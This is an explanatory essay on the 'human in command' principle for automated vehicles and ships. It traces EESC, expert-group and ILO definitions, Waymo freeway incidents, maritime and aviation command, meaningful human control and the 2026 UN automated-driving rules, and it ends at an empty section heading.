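# The "human in command" principle for automated vehicles and machinery

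## What does "human in command" mean, and where does the phrase come from?

"Human in command" is the principle that people should decide whether, when and how an automated machine operates, and should keep the power to overrule or stop it. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), through which employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups advise the European Union's institutions, brought the phrase into European policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017. The EESC and other bodies have since applied it to driverless vehicles and to the management of workers, but they have not settled on one definition. For vehicles, its meaning depends largely on which people and which kind of power the speaker has in mind.

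An incident in California illustrates the difficulty. On 30 August 2025 a grass fire closed Interstate 280 near Woodside in both directions, stranding a driverless taxi with one passenger in the back seat. The car belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi subsidiary. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that it first tried to keep driving south. It then pulled onto the shoulder and had to reverse, because highway patrol officers were turning drivers round and sending them back the wrong way to the nearest exit. An officer telephoned Waymo's dispatch, which authorised him to take the wheel. He drove the car the wrong way off the freeway and left it in a park-and-ride lot.

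Waymo, the officer and the California Department of Motor Vehicles each had some command over that car, but the passenger could not take over the driving. (Waymo did not say whether the passenger was an employee; it offered no public rides in the area at the time.) Waymo had sent the car down that freeway and had built the driving system that coped so badly with a road full of cars turning round. With a privately owned car, the operator and the manufacturer would be different parties. Waymo employs people who advise its cars from a distance, but here it had the officer drive the car. He could direct every driver on the road, yet he drove this car only after Waymo let him, so it took both of them to get it off the road. The Department, as regulator, had the power to take driverless cars off the state's freeways, which it used in November 2026.

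### The 2017 opinion

The EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) was an own-initiative opinion, meaning that no other EU institution had requested it. The Committee adopted it on 31 May 2017 with 159 votes in favour, 3 against and 14 abstentions, according to the EU's Official Journal. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' Group, led the drafting as rapporteur.

The opinion covers eleven areas, from ethics and privacy to warfare and superintelligence, and the principle takes up very little of it. One recommendation calls for a human-in-command approach to AI, in which development is safe, useful and responsible, machines "remain machines", and people keep control over them "at all times". The EESC (2019) repeated this recommendation in a later position paper. The phrase also appears in the opinion's passage on work, where the Committee wanted employees to help develop the AI systems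 they would work alongside, so that they kept enough autonomy and control and still took some pleasure in the job.

Muller meant more than an off switch, although the recommendation sounds like a demand for one when read alone. In the press release that accompanied the EESC's opinion, *Artificial Intelligence*, she argued that people should also be in command of "if, when and how AI is used". Her examples were choices that a whole society could get wrong even if every machine had a working off switch: whether people want a machine to do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions, and whether they will accept AI that may endanger their safety, privacy or autonomy.

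The opinion supports her reading. In it the Committee argued that someone must settle which decisions people may hand to AI, and when human intervention should be desirable or compulsory. It wanted policymakers, specialists, companies and civil-society organisations to draw up specific safety requirements together, and AI systems to enter use only once they met them. It also opposed legal personality for robots, because the people who build and use a machine would have less reason to prevent harm if the machine could bear liability. The Polish translation loses the distinction Muller was drawing, because it renders "human-in-command" as an approach based on "human control", though it keeps the English in brackets.

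Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports that Muller also gave a more legal account of the idea. She said a human should make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. The machine may make other decisions if a human can explain its reasons, and she linked this condition to a person being "in command". This version is hard to apply to a car. Steering at speed is plainly high-risk, so a strict reader could conclude that a human must do it, which would rule out driverless vehicles. A more lenient reader would treat the approval of the vehicle as the high-risk decision and leave the steering to the machine.

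An EESC opinion is not binding. The large majority shows that employers and unions could both accept the phrase, but that may be because the text committed them to so little. It contains no test for whether a person has retained control and does not specify who that person is.

### The definitions of 2019

Two expert bodies took up the phrase in 2019 and defined it differently. One, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission had appointed as an adviser, published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that year. Pratesi and Siebert's *Human Agency and Oversight*, an encyclopedia entry adapted from the guidelines, sets out the group's three modes of human oversight.

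With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the experts said is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. For example, driving software revises its steering and braking many times a second, so no person could review each revision. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene while engineers are designing the system and monitors it once it is running. With a human in command, people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

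The experts then said that being in command can include deciding not to use the system, setting how much discretion people keep while using it, or being able to override its decisions, but they didn't require any of these. On a literal reading, an operator could satisfy this definition with a machine that nobody can override while it runs, as long as somebody had weighed its effects and chosen to run it. That is weaker than the EESC's "at all times". To compensate, the experts called for more extensive testing and stricter governance where humans can exercise less oversight. They also wanted public enforcers to be able to exercise oversight within their mandates, which is the closest they came to specifying who the human is.

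The other body was the Global Commission on the Future of Work, an independent panel that the International Labour Organization (ILO) had convened under the South African president, Cyril Ramaphosa, and the Swedish prime minister, Stefan Löfven. The panel's *Work for a brighter future* (2019) endorses a human-in-command approach to AI, in which human beings, not algorithms, take the final decisions affecting work. The next sentence of the report is about software that manages and monitors employees through sensors and wearable devices, so the commissioners evidently had software that manages workers in mind more than machines on the shop floor. Their closing list of recommendations, however, refers more broadly to a human-in-command approach "to technology".

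Within its scope, the ILO panel's definition is the strictest. The Expert Group required only that people could step in, whereas the ILO panel wanted a person to take the final decision every time. But the panel's definition covers only decisions that affect people's work, so it applies to a passenger, a pedestrian or a fire crew behind a stalled taxi only if the taxi's behaviour counts as such a decision.

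| Version | What people do or can do | What it leaves open | The taxi on Interstate 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EESC, 2017 | Retain control over machines at all times; decide if, when and how to use them | Which people, and what counts as control | Someone can stop the car, and society has chosen to allow it |
| Expert Group: in the loop | Intervene in every decision cycle | Whether to use the system at all | Someone can correct each manoeuvre |
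| Expert Group: on the loop | Intervene in the design and monitor the running system | Whether the monitor can stop it | Engineers can change the software; staff watch the car |
| Expert Group: in command | Oversee the whole activity and its effects; decide when and how to use the system, or not to use it | Who decides, and whether an override is compulsory | The company or a regulator can keep the car off the freeway |
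| ILO Global Commission | Take the final decisions affecting work | Passengers, bystanders and the machine's own movements | A person decides on the remote staff's shifts and jobs; the car's route falls outside |

All of these versions concern the formal powers people hold. Philosophers use the term "meaningful human control" to discuss the separate question of whether people can actually exercise those powers.

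### From AI in general to driverless vehicles

The EESC turned to vehicles in 2018, when it adopted an opinion welcoming the European Commission's strategy for connected and automated driving, *On the road to automated mobility* (2018). The official summary of the opinion, *Connected and automated mobility (Communication)*, does not use the phrase "human in command", but several of its demands would fit under it. The Committee expected the public to accept driverless cars only once they were as safe for passengers as other transport systems. It wanted drivers to be trained in modern assistance systems, which the usual lessons for a licence do not cover. It asked employers and unions to plan together for the large-scale loss of jobs that full automation could bring, and eventually to negotiate collective agreements on its introduction. It also called for a reform of product liability law to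 cover products with embedded software.

The Committee explicitly linked the human-in-command principle to driverless vehicles at a conference in Helsinki on 21 November 2019. Three weeks earlier it had adopted a further opinion on AI, the EESC's *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), by 198 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions. According to European Interest, the conference's message was that driverless vehicles promise safety and better services but also raise concerns, so the principle should always apply. The principle was again explained with the 2017 formula that machines remain machines and people retain control at all times.

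Nobody at the conference seems to have explained what this means for a car with an empty driver's seat. If control requires a person who is ready to steer, the principle forbids such cars. The Committee is unlikely to have intended that, since one of the benefits it had praised in 2018 was mobility for people who cannot drive. Its statements are consistent only if the person in control can be outside the vehicle, or if control can mean deciding whether and where the vehicle runs, as in Muller's "if, when and how". This is a much looser requirement than the words "at all times" suggest.

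### The vocabulary of automated driving

What a human can command in a vehicle depends on how much of the driving the machine does. Engineers call the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road the driving task. A driver assistance system does part of this task, often steering and braking together, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. An automated driving system does the whole task without supervision, within set operating conditions. These conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and times for which the system's makers designed the system.

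SAE International, a standards organisation for engineers, sorts vehicles into six levels in a document called J3016.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises all the time |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within its operating conditions | Takes over when the system sends a request |
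| 4 | Performs the whole driving task within its operating conditions, and reaches a safe stop unaided if it cannot go on | Nothing; may be a passenger, or absent |
| 5 | As level 4, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. At level 3, the person who must take over is called the fallback user, and may look away from the road but must stay able to drive.

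European institutions set different thresholds for calling a vehicle self-driving or driverless. A summary of the European Parliament's report on automated driving, which the legislative tracking site Parltrack reproduces, treats a vehicle as self-driving from level 3 upwards. The EESC's 2018 summary groups levels 1 to 4 together as "semi-automatic" and reserves "driverless" for level 5. Under the EESC's scheme, a robotaxi that runs with nobody at the wheel, but only in certain cities, is semi-automatic. Strictly speaking, the EESC's remarks about driverless cars therefore apply only to vehicles that can drive themselves anywhere.

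Even the SAE's own line between levels 3 and 4 is open to dispute. It depends on what the vehicle does when it cannot continue. A level 4 system must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", roughly a stable stop that keeps the danger of a crash low. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers a robotaxi that is waiting for advice from a remote employee. He would call it level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label if it simply pauses in an active traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not. The label matters for command because level 3 requires a human who is ready to respond, and if the car is empty, that human would have to be remote.

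Remote assistance means advising a vehicle from a distance while it still does the driving, and remote driving means steering and braking it over a network. "Remote operator" covers people in either role and anyone who supervises from afar. Waymo's remote staff give assistance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) explains that they respond when a car's driving system sends a request, for instance at a construction site, and do not control the car directly. About 70 of them were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, so they cannot have been watching each car continuously.

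Remote advice can cause harm even though the adviser can't steer the car. In January 2026 a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, after a remote assistant wrongly told it that it could. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported this from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. Remote assistance also doesn't guarantee that a car will move. Normally an employee signals the safest course and the car proceeds, but during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 cars stopped where they were, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributed some of the delays to a backlog caused by a sudden rush of requests for confirmation. Smith speculated that staff may have been able to reach the cars, but that the cars' software may have rejected everything they recommended. If that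 can happen, the adviser can influence the vehicle but doesn't command it.

### Three layers of command

Command over an automated machine has three layers: operating the machine, supervising it, and deciding whether to deploy it.

Operating means doing the task itself, which for a vehicle is driving. In a level 4 taxi the software operates, unless someone such as a police officer gets into the front seat and takes over. Supervising means following the machine's work and correcting, advising or stopping it. The driver of a level 2 car supervises from behind the wheel, and a remote assistant does a more limited version of the same job from another city. Deploying means deciding whether the machine runs at all, and on which roads, at what hours and under what safeguards. Companies, regulators, legislators and, in workplaces, employers make most of these decisions.

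The Expert Group's "in the loop" applies to the operating and supervising layers. Its "in command", like Muller's "if, when and how", is mostly about deployment. People who disagree about whether a driverless car can have a human in command are often talking about different layers.

A decision in one layer can change who acts in another, as it did in California in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The regulator then barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, effective 11 November. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the faults, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). This was a deployment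 decision that no one supervising an individual car could have made. It also put people back into the vehicles, as Waymo planned to continue highway testing with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

A few days later Waymo, as the manufacturer, recalled its fleet to change how the software handles closed freeway lanes and junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. Hogan noted in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the cars stayed in service because the recall was a software update. Waymo was changing how all its cars operate, and no one had to touch a steering wheel to do it.

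Who controls the deployment layer is a political matter. Texas has barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, so Austin cannot decide whether autonomous taxis run in the city, though it can train its police to move a stopped one. The state itself did not require authorisation until the end of May 2026. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer scanned a code on the side of the car, reached the company's staff and drove the car into a parking garage.

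## When does a person who is formally in command have meaningful control?

Maritime and aviation law put one person in command of a ship or aircraft long before software could operate either. These rules are probably the closest legal model for a human in command of a vehicle, and they are much more specific than the EESC's opinions.

### Command at sea and in the air

At sea the person in command is the master, or captain. Under Britain's Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997, nobody, including the ship's owner, may stop the master from carrying out a decision that the master judges necessary for safe navigation. The regulations implement part of an international treaty on ship safety. They leave harbour masters and pilots (local navigators who guide ships into port) with their own powers, so the master's authority has some limits close to shore.

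The International Safety Management Code, which the European Union (2006) made binding in its member states, also requires a shipping company to give the master "the overriding authority and the responsibility" for decisions about safety and pollution. The company must make sure that the master is qualified for command, knows its safety system thoroughly and gets enough support to do the job safely, so appointing someone as master isn't enough to comply.

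In American aviation law the equivalent is the pilot in command. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a section of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), makes this pilot directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain in writing afterwards if the regulator asks. However, Speciale and Venhuizen point out in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* that the rules often don't settle which pilot is in command when there is more than one in the cockpit.

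Final authority gives a pilot little control over an aircraft the pilot does not understand. The captains of the two Boeing 737 MAX jets that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, had full legal command. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, attribute the crashes to faulty sensors on a new automatic control system and to poor design and testing. The pilots did not understand the system and did not manage to intervene. They also did not know that it was on board, though this fits the first crash better, since Boeing had told airlines about the system before the second.

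### The master of a ship with nobody aboard

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has had to decide what role the master has when a ship has no crew aboard. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary for now, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026).

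Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, every such ship, however automated, should still have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment, and a new master should have enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation before taking over.

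Much of the code gives the master the means to do this job. The master approves the voyage plan before the navigation system can use it, and should receive the ship's alerts at all times. The override should be simple to operate, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. Remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome, which seems hard for someone who has been watching a screen for hours. The one-master rule limits each ship to one master at a time, but does not itself limit how many ships a master may have.

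IMO aims to adopt a binding version of the code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee also postponed a Saudi proposal to cover the interaction between humans and automation, leaving it for a trial period in which states gain experience with the code. It saw no need yet for separate rules on delegating the master's duties. Both matters heavily affect whether a master on land can do the job.

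A Norwegian project shows how easily an operator can be described as in control before the necessary equipment exists. Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues reviewed trials that included AutoFerry, a small autonomous passenger ferry in Trondheim, in *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*. At the start of 2021, the ferry's human operator was "said to be in the loop" and able to intervene from a remote control centre, but none of the projects in the review had built such a centre or planned its operation in detail. During early tests, a fault in the positioning system had made the ferry run into the harbour.

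### Tracking and tracing

The theory of meaningful human control is an attempt to specify what that ferry lacked. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it to demand that people, not algorithms, stay in control of decisions to use force. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely with two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes both as necessary, so a system that fails either is not under meaningful human control.

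Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons call for something different. A car that slows down near a child on the kerb because its makers designed it to avoid hurting people is tracking a human reason. A second car might slow at the same spot only because the speed limit drops there. Its behaviour looks the same, but it would have kept its speed if the child had been standing fifty metres earlier.

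The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. An engineer who knows the software thoroughly but does not realize she will have to answer for it does not meet this condition, and neither does an executive who approves a system he could not explain.

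Trained professionals at the controls can fail this test too. Dynamic positioning systems hold ships in place automatically, and operators have described working with them as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once and the operators struggled to get an overview. Calvert and colleagues link accidents with these systems to poor alarms, training and understanding of how the whole system works, and treat this as a weakness in tracing.

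Neither condition requires anyone to steer. The reason lies in the theory's origins, which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) traces to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In 1998 they argued that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise, as long as it came from a process of their own that responds to reasons. In a standard example, a learner driving a car with dual controls turns right because she wants to, but her instructor would have forced a right turn if she had tried anything else. She is responsible for the turn even though she could not have made the car go left. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process beyond the person's mind, so that it can include software, other people and a long delay between a decision and its effects.

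On this view, a distant person can control a vehicle by shaping how it responds. *Automated Vehicles*, by Calvert, Johnsen and George, describes an automated car blocked by double-parked vehicles. The car could get past by crossing the solid line in the middle of the road, but its safety settings prevent it from doing so without permission. Staff at a traffic management centre can give that permission for the one occasion. A person there judges that the exception is reasonable, and the car acts on that judgement without anyone at the centre steering it.

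If a designer's intentions count, a manufacturer might too easily claim meaningful human control over anything it built on purpose. The tracing condition is supposed to prevent this by requiring that someone understand how the finished product behaves in traffic, which good intentions do not show. But the condition is difficult to apply when hundreds of people each understand one part. *Human-controllable AI* lists the involvement of several people, and of simpler subsystems that contribute to the outcome, as open difficulties for it.

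### Applying the theory to vehicles

Judging whether a car tracks human reasons requires deciding which reasons count. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sorted these reasons into levels, using an older model of driving by John Michon. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) applies their scheme to Tesla owners and gives examples at each level. Respecting the traffic rules is a moral reason, going home is a strategic one, overtaking is a tactical one, and steering belongs to the operational level. A car tracks a driver's wish to change lanes smoothly only if the driver would call the manoeuvre smooth.

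Reasons at different levels can conflict, as when a driver who is late wants to go faster than the law allows. Calvert and colleagues order these reasons by how close they are to the act of driving. Society's values and the law are "distal", while what the driver intends at this moment is "proximal". A distal reason can still affect the car's behaviour through its design. If a model's sensors work badly at dusk, its makers can restrict its operating conditions to daylight, and lawmakers can ban its use outside those conditions. The wish not to hurt people then affects what the car does at dusk even if nobody in it is thinking about safety.

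The same researchers use the theory to criticise merely nominal responsibility, in which manufacturers and the law may expect a driver to take over in an emergency when that is psychologically or physically unreasonable. They cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over. At motorway speed, a car covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds.

The ideas above do not specify what an engineer should build. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, addresses this problem. Suryana began by asking experts about everyday but ethically ambiguous manoeuvres, such as overtaking a cyclist. The reasons they gave came from several levels at once and varied with the situation, so a fixed list of values would not have captured them.

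The next step was to put such reasons into a form that software can use. Suryana's method starts with several paths the car could take. It scores each path against the reasons of each person involved, combines the scores for each person, accounts for the balance between people and then selects a path. This evaluation runs alongside the car's existing planning and control software, so engineers don't need to design a new controller. It also makes the choice easier to inspect afterwards. Because the method cannot determine how much a cyclist's safety should weigh against a driver's hurry, a person has to set that weight in the scoring and presumably has to answer for it.

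Suryana's approach suits software with separate, inspectable stages. Some newer driving software relies on large neural networks, where the reasons are much harder to locate. *CARE Drive* (2026) notes that earlier engineering work on meaningful human control used modular designs. It proposes a framework for evaluating whether vision-language models, which process images and text together, respond to human reasons when driving.

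Suryana also asked whether meaningful control can be measured in practice. In simulator experiments, behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking during particular events but could not establish tracing. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which participants dealt with dangerous overtaking situations on a two-way road, in a car that controlled its speed fully and its steering partly. The researchers combined behavioural measurements with questionnaires and participants' own accounts, because vehicle data can record that a driver braked, but not whether she understood the system or thought she was answerable for it. A regulator who relied on vehicle data alone could therefore check parts of tracking, but not tracing.

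One of the propositions accompanying the dissertation is that people who oversee an automated car will keep feeling responsible only as long as the situation seems potentially dangerous to them. These propositions are claims for debate, not findings. If this one is true, the more relaxing a driver-assistance system is, the worse it will be at keeping its driver responsible in any sense beyond the legal one.

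### An inattentive driver and an empty driver's seat

Suppose two cars approach the same motorway roadworks, where cones close one lane and a worker is walking behind them. The first car has driver assistance. Its driver is watching a film on her phone, although the law and the owner's manual make her responsible for supervising the system. The second is a driverless taxi with a passenger in the back. Its well-run operator has tested the software on roadworks, trains its remote staff, and has given a named safety director the knowledge and power to withdraw the fleet.

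| Condition | Driver-assistance car, inattentive driver | Driverless taxi, well-run operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking: do not hit the worker | Fails if the software misses the cones, as nobody is watching to correct it | Passes if the taxi changes lane or stops safely |
| Tracking: take the occupant where she wants to go | Passes until the roadworks | Passes, unless caution strands her |
| Tracing: someone understands the system | Doubtful for the driver; its engineers may | Passes: the safety director does |
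| Tracing: that person knows they are answerable | The driver on paper; the engineers perhaps not | Passes, if the director's role is real |

The first car fails to track the worker's safety because tracking depends on both the car and the driver, and the driver is not paying attention. The same car and software could track it with an attentive driver. Making the driver responsible does not restore her attention, and experiments would have to establish how far drivers can sustain it.

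Whether tracing leads to her depends on how she came to be watching a film. We blame a drunk driver who cannot brake in time because he was in control when he decided to drink and drive. Similarly, if she knew what the car could not do and picked up the phone anyway, responsibility can be traced back to that choice. That conclusion is harder to justify if the car had handled every journey for a year and its advertising suggested that it hardly needed her. She would then have misunderstood the system, and we would have to look for someone at the manufacturer who could foresee that drivers would stop watching.

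The taxi does better on nearly every line of the table, even though nobody is driving it. But most of its passes assume that it is "well run". The closures of November 2026 show that a real operator can fail the first line, because Waymo's cars drove into a construction zone they should have avoided. Tracing seems to have held up better, since the regulator knew which company to bar and the company was able to change its software. But a person has to meet the tracing condition, not a company. If the engineers understood the fault and only the executives expected to answer for it, no individual met both halves of the condition.

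A badly run taxi service would be worse than the inattentive driver. She might at least look up from her phone.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position the driver may be in a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argued, attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automated systems that had helped to cause them.

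Philosophers had worried about the opposite problem, a "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias described in 2004. In such a gap, a learning machine causes harm and nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame. A moral crumple zone is easier to overlook because someone is formally responsible, even though that person is the wrong one to blame.

Moving the human to a control room does not remove the problem. The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that it could pass a school bus was still the nearest human in the chain. A master on land under IMO's code could end up in the same position, responsible for a ship at all times but possibly with very little warning of a problem. The code's provisions on time, information and a working override are sensible protections, but they are voluntary, so a shipping company could keep the master responsible without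 fully providing them.

A defender of clear responsibility could reply that someone has to answer for accidents, and that a company which expects to pay for them has a reason to design well. The EESC made a similar argument in 2017 when it opposed legal personality for robots. Hoem and colleagues report that two carmakers, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz, have said they would take responsibility for their autonomous cars.

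This is a good argument for making companies responsible, but it doesn't justify blaming the operator. If the driver answers for every crash, the manufacturer's cheapest response is a sterner warning in the manual, and it has much less reason to pay for a better way to detect when the driver has stopped watching. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a related danger the "active responsibility gap". People who design or use a system may lack the awareness, ability or motivation to see their obligations for how it behaves. Liability can supply the motivation if it falls on someone who can change the design.

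Shipping law makes both the master and the company answerable. The master is responsible for decisions on safety, but the company needs a certificate from the government whose flag the ship flies, or from a body acting for it. That government should withdraw the certificate if it finds a major failure in the company's safety management. A company that gave its masters authority without adequate support could therefore lose its right to operate ships. A similar rule for vehicles would answer much of Elish's objection while still holding careless drivers responsible.

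### Does "in command" add anything?

The cases suggest that command and meaningful control can each exist without the other. Meaningful control requires a responsive machine and an answerable person. The Boeing captains had command without meaningful control. Conversely, a taxi could respond well to the needs of people in Austin and have a safety director who understands it and answers for it, even if the city had no power to keep it off the streets.

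A supporter of the theory could object that society's values are among the distal reasons a system should track, so a taxi that a city does not want already fails the tracking condition. That stretches tracking rather far, because a company can conscientiously take a city's reasons into account and still decide for itself. Command means that someone other than the company has the right to decide, including deciding not to use the machine at all, which was Muller's point in 2017.

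Command also identifies a person in advance. The tracing condition is met if at least one suitable person exists somewhere in the system's design or operation, and investigators might take months to find out who that was. A ship has one master at any moment, and a harbour authority can ask for them by that title. The master or the pilot can also authorise actions that the ordinary rules forbid. A car stuck behind double-parked vehicles needs someone who can do the same.

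The concept of meaningful control provides a test of whether the person formally in command can exercise that command. The result will usually be a matter of degree. Another of Suryana's propositions is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". The law can't easily work in degrees, because a court or a police officer needs to know whether a given person was in command. Legislators therefore have to decide how much control a person needs before it is fair to put them in command, and the theory doesn't provide that threshold.

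## What do the rules for automated vehicles require of a human?

Vehicle law seldom uses the phrase "human in command". It divides the authority that a ship's master holds alone among drivers, users, keepers, operators, supervisors and manufacturers. One person may have the right to start an automated vehicle and another the power to stop it, while a company is legally responsible for how it drives. This division depends on the country and on whether its law treats the system as driver assistance or as automated driving.

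### A treaty that requires a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Read literally, this rules out a car with an empty driver's seat. Under Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, the requirement counts as satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and its legislation on operating such vehicles.

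Article 34bis does not specify who takes over the driver's duties, so each country has to assign them. It also does not cover a taxi that lawfully runs without a driver in one country once the taxi enters a neighbouring country that has no such legislation. Neither the United States nor China is a party to the convention, so their rules developed separately.

### Driver assistance: the human answers for everything

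*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has applied since 22 September 2024 to "driver control assistance systems", which correspond to level 2. The driver starts the system, can override it and remains responsible for everything the vehicle does.

However, vehicles are making more of the decisions. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed expanded rules that let a car start a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take both hands off the wheel during the manoeuvre on motorways, but must keep them on the wheel on other roads, including city streets. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, objected in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the human would still be fully liable in law. Its *Briefing* (2026) adds that at roundabouts and pedestrian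 crossings drivers would have little or no chance to override the car unless they already had a foot on the brake.

ETSC campaigns against these systems, and it would take crash data to show whether they cause more crashes, but ETSC's legal point holds either way. Under the earlier rules, a driver who was liable for an overtaking manoeuvre had at least agreed to it. The expanded rules no longer require that agreement but still hold the driver liable, which brings the driver closer to Elish's moral crumple zone.

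The main safeguard is that the car checks whether the driver is looking ahead. A separate EU rule, the General Safety Regulation, extends a similar check to ordinary driving. It has required an "advanced driver distraction warning" in new car models since July 2024 and in every new car since July 2026. The system follows the driver's gaze, in practice with a camera, and warns drivers who look away from the road for about six seconds at town speeds or three and a half seconds at higher speeds. It must process the images inside the car, delete them at once and keep them from third parties.

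A camera of this kind can detect where the driver's eyes are pointing but, as ETSC notes, not whether the driver is thinking about the road.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that UNECE hosts, approved two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems, with the same technical content but different legal effect. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that such a regulation binds the countries that apply it and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to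 put it into national law.

The session record in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom among those that voted for the GTR. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Regulation No. 185 was still not in force in early December 2026. In a formal notice to governments dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will come into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in roughly a month.

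Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer. It must run a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last vehicle leaves the road. Auditors check this system. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. For the roadworks discussed earlier, it might claim that the car will not hit a worker, argue that the car recognises cones and slows down, and support this with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, report serious events to the authorities and fix the problems it finds. Each vehicle carries a recorder for safety-relevant data.

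These duties resemble those of a shipping company under the International Safety Management Code, but neither UN instrument creates a post like that of a ship's master.

The rules require the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" but set no numerical pass mark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adopting the GTR but complained that nobody can yet measure that standard. It also doubted that any government has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the text expects. The Alliance has an obvious interest in lighter review, but Britain, which voted for the GTR, has found related gaps. In a September 2026 paper, summarised by the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, it identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

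In an "end-to-end" system, a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan has also raised the concern that investigators may be unable to establish why such a system crashed. If so, the manufacturer can still present a safety case, but nobody can explain a particular decision, so the tracing condition becomes harder to meet.

### When the machine has to approve the human

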